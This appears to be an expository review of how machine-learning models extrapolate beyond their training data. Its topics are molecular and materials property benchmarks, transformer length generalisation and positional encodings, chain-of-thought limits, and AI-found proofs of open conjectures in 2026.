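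Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the true value everywhere. On average, the error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error almost exactly. In one example with 50 training sites, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. Disagreement between the trees of the random forest, a common measure of uncertainty, did not track the true errors, much as the band from 100 ReLU networks had missed the parabola.

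The simulations were a favourable test because the inputs almost completely determined the output. A high index means that nothing in the data supports a prediction, but the prediction may still be right. The importance weights come from the training data, so an input that hardly varied there will get a low weight even if it matters greatly beyond that range. The index also measures only the inputs, so it can miss a record output that comes from ordinary-looking inputs.

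### Holding out the extremes

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, built a benchmark for extrapolation in property, with ten calculated properties of small organic molecules. For each property, they drew a smooth curve of how common each value is and held out the molecules with the rarest values. These were the rarest 10% for eight properties, from a collection of about 134,000 molecules, and the rarest 1,000 molecules for the other two, from a collection of about 10,000. A random sample of the rest served as the ordinary test. The idea is the same as withholding the largest floods, but at both ends. (If a property has two common values, the rule can also hold out molecules from the dip between them, which are within the training range.)

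One study compared 15 models: a random forest, a plain neural network, four transformers that read molecules as text, six graph networks and three graph-transformer hybrids. No model extrapolated well on every property. The best overall, the graph network GotenNet, had an average error three times as large on extreme values held out of training as on the ordinary test.

That average hides large differences between properties. In the table, the last column gives R² calculated within each tail and then averaged:

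| Property | GotenNet's error outside ÷ error inside | R² within the tails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.2 | 0.999 |
| Heat capacity | 1.5 | 0.990 |
| Gap between filled and empty electron levels | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| Density | 5.1 | 0.947 |
| Dipole moment | 6.8 | 0.111 |

The ratio alone is a poor guide. It is higher for density than for the electron gap, yet GotenNet ranked the extreme densities well and could hardly distinguish between the extreme gaps.

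Vibrational energy and heat capacity grow roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so a network that adds up contributions from atoms probably has the right inductive bias for predicting them. The gap and the dipole moment depend on how electrons spread over the whole molecule. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that all the models failed on these two properties because none received an explicit description of the electrons.

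They calculated R² within each tail because R² over both tails together can be high even when a model's predictions never leave the training range. Suppose the training values run from 0 to 10 and the test values are −3, −2, −1, 11, 12 and 13. A model that predicts 0 for the low three and 10 for the high three has a sum of squared errors of 28 and a total sum of squares of 298, so its R² is 0.91. But it cannot rank the molecules within either tail. The same effect probably explains why CGCNN had an R² of 0.914 on energies outside its training range even though its predictions stayed near that range.

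Many of the weaker models behaved in much the same way. Their predictions, plotted against the true values, formed an S-shaped curve that rose through the training range and flattened at both ends.

A random train-test split gives almost no warning of this. For heat capacity, these six models look nearly interchangeable on the ordinary test:

| Model | R², ordinary test | R² within the tails |
|---|---|---|
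| GotenNet | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| MACE (graph network) | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| TGNN (graph network) | 0.989 | 0.926 |
| Random forest | 0.988 | 0.011 |
| ChemBERTa (transformer) | 0.985 | 0.126 |
| Plain neural network | 0.982 | 0.903 |

The random forest and the plain network received the same inputs. The forest was slightly better on the ordinary test but useless in the tails, because it can only average training values. Across the benchmark, models that did badly on the ordinary test also did badly on the extremes, but a good score on the ordinary test did not guarantee good predictions of the extremes.

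Antoniuk and colleagues list identical errors outside the training range for two very different models, MoLFormer and Graphormer, on nine of the ten properties, which is probably a copying mistake. They also report that tuning a graph network's settings cut its error on extreme densities by 60%, but they chose the settings using the error on those same extremes, so 60% is an optimistic estimate of the gain.

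### Pretrained chemical models

Chemical foundation models first train on huge collections of molecules, a stage called pretraining, and then on the property of interest. Antoniuk and colleagues compared three of these models with and without pretraining. Pretraining cut the average error on the ordinary test by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for the Regression Transformer, but it hardly changed the average error on molecules with extreme values of the property.

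These models had been pretrained mostly to fill in hidden parts of a molecule's written formula, a task from which they may learn little about the molecule's properties. When Antoniuk and colleagues instead pretrained a graph network on another property of the same molecules, its error on the extremes fell if the two properties were strongly correlated and rose if the correlation was below about 0.35.

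Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, studied a model pretrained on energies and the forces between atoms. They used eight of the BOOM properties and compared three ways of adapting the model with training the same network from scratch:

| Method | Accuracy gain, ordinary test | Accuracy gain, extremes |
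|---|---|---|
| Adjust all weights to the new property | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Freeze the pretrained network and train only a new output part | −37% | 7.8% |
| Adjust all weights, but keep training on forces as well | 17.3% | 17.1% |

Adjusting all the weights blurred distinctions that the model had learned in pretraining, such as the one between nitrogen and oxygen atoms. Continuing to train on forces largely preserved these distinctions, but the force data had to match the task. When it came from inorganic crystals instead of organic molecules, errors on three electronic properties outside the training range were 20% higher on average, which was worse than using no force data at all.

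With Zhang and colleagues' method, the error for the electron gap is still five times as large on the extremes as on the ordinary test, and the ratio averaged over the eight properties is about four. They say that the method closes the generalisation gap, but it has closed only the gap between the two percentage gains. The new model's errors on the extremes are smaller than GotenNet's for most of the properties, but its errors on the ordinary test fell even more, so its average ratio is higher.

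Sugiura and Mizoguchi had more success with frozen networks. They fed the internal values of three pretrained graph networks into a simple regression. Its error on energies outside the training range was 0.205 eV per atom, compared with 0.378 for CGCNN. In a harder test, they trained on alloys in a 2018 database and predicted the formation energies of those added by 2021. These energies ran up to 4.4 eV per atom, while the training maximum was 1.6. Above that maximum, the error was 0.88 for their method and 2.78 for CGCNN. Always predicting 1.6 would have given errors of at most about 2.8, so CGCNN must have placed many of these very unstable alloys well inside the training range.

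The comparison favours the new method because it combines three pretrained networks, whereas CGCNN is a single network. The target also suits the new method, whose networks were pretrained on energies. Most of Zhang and colleagues' targets were other quantities. A simple regression on hand-made descriptors had an error of 2.26 on the same alloys, so simplicity alone does not explain the result. The new method also did worse on compounds of graphite, the only electrically neutral host crystal in the data.

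General-purpose models now outperform specialised ones on chemical property prediction, according to *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (2026). It is hard to test whether the general-purpose models extrapolate because, as Antoniuk and colleagues point out, nobody can define what is outside a language model's training data without knowing what it was trained on.

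### Predicting from differences

Bilinear transduction changes the question that the network has to answer. Instead of predicting a material's property from its description, the network starts from a known material, called the anchor, and the difference between the two descriptions. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, adapted it to materials and molecules. The prediction is

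y = f(x − a) · g(a)

where x describes the new material and a the anchor. The networks f and g each output a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results.

The parabola y = x² shows why this can work. Since (a + d)² = a² + 2ad + d², the right answer is the product of the lists (1, 2d, d²) and (a², a, 1). Suppose that the training data cover x from 0 to 3. To predict at x = 5, take 3 as the anchor, so that d = 2. The training data contain anchors near 3 and differences of 2, such as the one between 0 and 2. If f and g have learned the right lists, the prediction is 1 × 9 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 25, which is correct. Although x = 5 is outside the training range, the anchor and the difference are both within the ranges covered in training. This is no longer possible beyond x = 6, where even the nearest anchor is more than 3 away, and 3 is the largest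 difference in the training data.

Segal and colleagues train on pairs in which the anchor has the lower property value. For a new material, they choose the anchor so that the difference between the two is as similar as possible to a difference between two training materials. To predict the stiffness of a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium (B₄ReU), the method chose BiHoPd as the anchor. These two compounds have little in common, but the difference between them resembles the difference between BiDyPd and B₄ReTh in the training data, because holmium is next to dysprosium in the periodic table and uranium is close to thorium.

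The method assumes that similar changes in composition or structure cause similar changes in the property, whatever the starting point. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the training pairs cover enough combinations of anchor and difference, and the product needs only a limited number of terms. The guarantee was also designed for inputs outside the training range, so Segal and colleagues warn that it may not fully apply to their problem, in which the output is outside the training range.

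They tested the method by holding out the top 5% of values for 12 properties of solids. It had the lowest average error on 10 of them, compared with ridge regression (a form of linear regression) and two networks. The gains over CrabNet, generally the strongest of these, ranged from about 20% for bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, to almost nothing for some other properties. Within the training range, its errors were higher than CrabNet's on all 12 properties, by about 60% for bulk modulus in one database. Using it only for candidates that might break records would avoid much of this extra error, but someone first has to identify them.

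### Ranking, checking and retraining

A search for materials with record properties can succeed even when predictions are inaccurate, as long as the best candidates rank near the top. When Li and colleagues trained a graph network without oxygen compounds, it consistently overestimated those compounds' formation energies, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. Segal and colleagues measured what share of a model's top picks were truly among the highest values. They counted each mistaken pick from the ordinary range 19 times, because ordinary materials are 19 times as common. For bulk modulus in one database, bilinear transduction scored 60% and the best alternative scored 22%. For elastic anisotropy, which measures how stiffness varies with direction, bilinear transduction scored only 3%, and one of the other networks did better.

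Researchers can then calculate the true values of the top candidates with DFT, add them to the training data and repeat the search. Each round extends the training range, so the next requires less extrapolation. Antoniuk and colleagues cite a study in which three rounds cut the prediction error by 83%. In another study they cite, the search found a molecule with an oscillator strength (a measure of how strongly it absorbs light) of 27.7, compared with a maximum of 9.3 in the original data and 13 in a search without retraining.

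The first round still depends on a useful ranking of the molecules. For the electron gap in BOOM, no model had an R² above 0.28 within the tails, so a search for record gaps would start with little guidance about which extreme molecules to calculate first.

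## Transformers given longer sequences than they were trained on

Language models have the same problem when an input is longer than any in their training data. Dubois and colleagues made this connection in 2019. They assumed, without testing it, that a network fails once its inputs or internal values leave the training range, citing as partial support the 2005 river study that added an estimated maximum flood to the training data. They then designed a network to keep its internal values within that range for inputs of any length.

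The part they redesigned was attention, which is also the core of a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or single digits) and represents each one by a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. To update token t, it compares t's query with the key of every token s and takes an average of the values, weighted by

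exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

where d is the length of each query. In models that generate text, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The formula compares contents and ignores order, so designers normally add a position encoding, which supplies information about where each token stands.

Dubois and colleagues designed an attention mechanism that picks a point between 0 (the first token of the input) and 1 (the last) and concentrates on the tokens near it. The range is the same for an input of 50 tokens as for an input of 5. They tested the mechanism in a recurrent network, on a task that applies a chain of lookup tables to a three-digit binary string. Training chains had up to four tables. With the transformer's attention, the best of the standard kinds, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the chain had three more tables. The new attention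 did much better. Everything the network wrote was correct, but it often stopped before the end of the chain. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the network counted its steps and became more likely to stop once the count, unlike position, went beyond its training range.

### The eleventh digit

Suppose a transformer trains on sums of two numbers with up to 10 digits each, using one token per digit. The longest example has 10 digits, a plus sign, 10 more digits, an equals sign and an 11-digit answer, which makes 33 tokens. A sum of two 11-digit numbers can need 36. In the simplest learned position encoding, the model has a table with a separate list of adjustable numbers for each position. As *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) points out, training leaves the entries for unseen positions at their random starting values. Here those are positions 34 to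 36, so the end of the answer depends partly on random numbers.

Encoding the distance between tokens avoids the untrained entries, but the relevant distances still change with the length of the numbers. The last digit of the answer depends on the last digit of each number. The last digit of the first number is 23 places back in the 10-digit sum, 25 places back in the 11-digit sum, and 2n + 3 places back for n digits. A model that had learned ten separate distances, one for each training length, would fit the training data perfectly and fail on 11-digit sums.

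The main encodings behave differently at new lengths:

| Encoding | How position enters | Beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (GPT-3) | A trained list of numbers for each position | There is no trained entry |
| Sinusoidal absolute (the original transformer) | Sines and cosines of the position | Values exist, but in new combinations |
| T5's relative bias | A trained number for each distance, added to the match between query and key | All distances above a threshold share one number |
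| ALiBi (BLOOM) | A penalty proportional to distance | The penalty keeps growing |
| Rotary (LLaMA) | A rotation of queries and keys by angles proportional to position | Some angles exceed those in training |
| None | Only the rule that tokens attend backwards | No explicit position value leaves its range |

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared all of these except the learned table. They trained transformers with about 107 million weights on ten tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. In most tasks, training lengths went up to 20 and test lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at the lengths seen in training. At longer lengths, the transformer with no position encoding ranked best on average, just ahead of T5's method. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and the rotary and sinusoidal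 encodings did badly.

A transformer can work out positions without a positional encoding because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the marker at the start of the text has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0. If token t attends equally to all t tokens so far, the average of their values is 1/t, from which later layers can calculate t. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist, although the attention patterns of their trained models looked more like those of T5's distance-based method.

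They also trained three larger models, with 1.3 billion weights, on computer code in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The table gives their perplexity on files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It should fall as the model receives more context.

| Context (tokens) | No encoding | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
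| 1,024 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| 1,200 | 2.16 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 1,400 | 2.12 | 2.31 | 251.68 |

The rotary model was the best of the three at its training length but useless at 1,400 tokens. A likely cause is that longer sequences produce angles that never occurred in training, though Kazemnejad and colleagues did not isolate this effect. Rotary encoding uses many speeds of rotation. With the usual settings, the slowest turns through only about 7° in 1,024 tokens, reaches 9° at 1,400, and would need some 54,000 to complete a circle. A network given sin x and cos x could continue a sine wave accurately because the angles repeat, but the slowest rotary angles do not repeat within these lengths.

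ALiBi's low perplexity should be interpreted with some caution, because recent tokens are often enough to predict the next one, even if a model mostly ignores distant text. ALiBi and the model without a positional encoding also got worse beyond about 1,800 tokens.

Another remedy exposes the model to a wider range of position numbers without training it on longer text. The five tokens in a training sequence might be numbered 3, 90, 212, 340 and 467 instead of 1 to 5. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) reports strong accuracy on sequences of 41 to 500 tokens after training on at most 40. Training was also more than seven times as fast per step as training on sequences of up to 500 tokens.

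### Why counting extends and addition does not

A transformer can fail on longer sequences even when its training has covered every position in them. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used a learned table of positions, but packed several examples into each training window and shifted them at random, so that training adjusted every entry. A model trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect at 100, and models trained to copy up to 40 distinct tokens could copy 50. But on addition and parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s), accuracy was no better than chance once the input was five or more tokens longer than in training.

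Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with RASP-L, a small programming language in which a single transformer layer can carry out each line. It has no loops, and the only arithmetic it allows on positions is comparing them or moving by one place. They conjecture that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that are wrong.

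Counting is easy to write in RASP-L. The program reads the target number, stops if the last number written equals it, and otherwise writes the next number. These steps do not depend on the sequence's length. Addition in the usual format requires looking 2n + 3 places back, which RASP-L does not allow.

The conjecture also suggests how to make addition easier. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9. The labels let a model match digits by their letters, and the reversed order makes each carry available by the time the model needs it. When the training numbers ran to more than 40 digits, most models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. Like the built-in minimum in the road-network example, the new format provides a step that the model would otherwise have to extrapolate.

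The conjecture describes a pattern but does not prove that transformers learn these programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy for a large transformer, because random starting weights would tend to mix many computations together. Still, identifying the lack of loops as a problem has proved useful. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that models that repeat the same layers more times for harder inputs generalized to longer sequences than standard transformers did.

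### A line plus a wave

A prompt can also fall outside the training data without being longer than the training sequences. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on lists of points from unknown functions. Half the lists came from straight lines and half from sine waves. The model predicted further points well when given a few points from a new line or wave.

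When a model trained on both lines and waves was given points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one of the two dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially. A model trained only on lines still gave roughly the line of best fit. The model trained on both had learned to recognise which family a prompt came from, which did not help with a mixture of the two. Its predictions also deteriorated for waves whose frequencies were extremely rare in training.

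These experiments are old, and their models were tiny by 2026 standards. Most were trained on a single artificial task. But the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained, which is seldom true of a large language model.

### Moving the limit, and proving where it lies

A transformer can learn to handle longer sequences gradually by training on its own answers. The model attempts problems slightly longer than those in its training data, a filter keeps the answers that seem correct, and the model trains on them before attempting longer problems. *Self-improving transformers overcome easy-to-hard and length generalization challenges*, which *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites, takes this approach. If each round adds one digit, the model progresses from 10-digit to 100-digit sums in 90 rounds without extrapolating by more than one digit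 at a time.

This method resembles the repeated retraining used to search for new materials, but that search gets its correct values from DFT. Here, any wrong answer that passes the filter becomes training data. The method also needs some correct answers to start with, and a model that does no better than chance just past its training length may not produce enough.

Theorists have studied when success at longer lengths is guaranteed. A 1967 result by Gold implies that, for many kinds of rule, a learner given longer and longer examples eventually settles on the right rule, but it does not establish how long the examples must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives guarantees that include the required length, which depends on how complex the true rule is.

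*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on inputs of every length. The theorem covers only a restricted family of functions, so it is consistent with Dubois and colleagues' point that infinitely many functions fit the same training data. Similarly, two quadratics that agree at three points agree everywhere, although infinitely many other curves pass through those points.

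The proof treats a transformer as a machine that moves between internal states as it reads. For example, a machine with two states can track whether it has read an even number of 1s. Any other two-state machine that gives the same answers on all strings of up to two symbols will also give the same answers on all longer strings. For machines with more states, longer strings may be needed to rule out a difference.

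These conditions are hard to meet in practice. The true rule has to be one that such a transformer can express, and the trained model has to match it exactly on every input up to the required length, which may be far greater than any length in the training data. More data of the same length would not help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that in many cases neither the number of examples nor the size of the model determines success.

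### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that it works only on problems close to the training data, regardless of the model's design or size.

One study tested models on strings of letters with two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write both the intermediate string and the answer.

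| Test problems | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Pairs of operations from training | 100% |
| A new pair made of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A pair with one operation absent from training | 0% |
| A pair with no operation from training | 0% |

In the second row, the models' intermediate steps were right but their answers were wrong. When models trained on the two operations in one order were tested on the other order, which gives the same result, every answer was right but every intermediate step was wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models they trained from scratch, with up to 3 billion weights, and in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion weights.

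This result may not hold for all language models, because the length test used a single training length. Zhou and colleagues had already found that even counting does not extend under that condition. If every example has four letters, "write four letters" fits the data as well as the intended rule. The failure on three-letter strings supports this reading, because those were shorter than the training strings.

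Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which limits the average error on new data to

training error + 2B × distance + a sampling term

where B is the largest possible error and the distance between the training and test data runs from 0 to 1. If the test contains only lengths that never occurred in training, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B anyway, so the theorem predicts neither success nor failure on new lengths.

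Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a small amount of data on the new operations, about 0.015% of the fine-tuning set, quickly brought the models up to high accuracy. They take this as a sign that the models depend on similar patterns in their training data, but it also suggests that the models had little left to learn. They acknowledge that letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can measure how far a question is from those models' training data.

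Earlier evidence on written steps is mixed. Of the mathematical and reasoning tasks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tried, written steps helped only with addition. Zhou and colleagues had the model compute parity by writing a running tally with labelled positions. This worked on 50-symbol strings in most runs once the training strings were longer than 35 symbols. They also showed that a badly chosen format could make an easy task harder. Written steps seem to help when each one is simple for a transformer.

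### Proofs of long-open conjectures

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes them as including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that, for large systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p), finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when some choice of values satisfies 99%. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a system that checks every logical step.

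The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. She told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of representing information with built-in redundancy. *Dana's talk on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture* (Aaronson, 2026) summarises a later talk in which she explained how the proof gets around the obstacles that had stopped attempts with the two standard codes.

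Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture using ideas from a distant field. A startup used a Claude model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, others soon confirmed that the proof's Lean code checks.

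A proof of an open conjecture combines familiar kinds of step in a new way, which Zhao and colleagues' models could not do. Their broad claim therefore does not hold for the strongest models of 2026. Counting every argument built from familiar steps as part of the training distribution would make the claim consistent with these proofs, but the claim would then no longer predict any of the failures in their experiment.

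The results on small transformers still hold, because a single pass through a network differs from a long search. A single pass has a fixed number of steps and produces one token. It is a learned function, like the networks that fitted x² or river flow, and can fail in the same way outside its training range. A model that writes down each result and reads it back can repeat a step as often as the problem requires. Zhou and colleagues describe this as splitting an n-step problem into n one-step problems.

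When a model adds two numbers digit by digit, each step combines two digits and a carry. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 such cases, and short sums can cover them all. A 100-digit sum contains no new cases, so a model that has learned all 200 can solve it if it can still find the right digits and stop in the right place.

Errors build up over a long chain of steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. If a checker catches every error and the model gets one more attempt at the step, with the same chance of success, each step fails once in 10,000 times and the whole chain succeeds 99% of the time.

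Lean is a checker of this kind. It applies the same fixed rules to any proof, however different from the training data, so the checking involves no extrapolation. Aaronson does not describe how OpenAI's model searched or whether it used Lean during the search. Not all of the 372 results had a Lean version, and OpenAI retracted one, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

The model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved roughly one in ten, using about three hours of heavy computing for each one solved. A mathematician can discard the failures, but a forecaster cannot check a predicted record flood before it arrives. Search still depends on what the network has learned, because the network must propose useful steps often enough for the checker to have something to accept. The 372 results did not include a proof that P ≠ NP, though Aaronson suspects that one was attempted.
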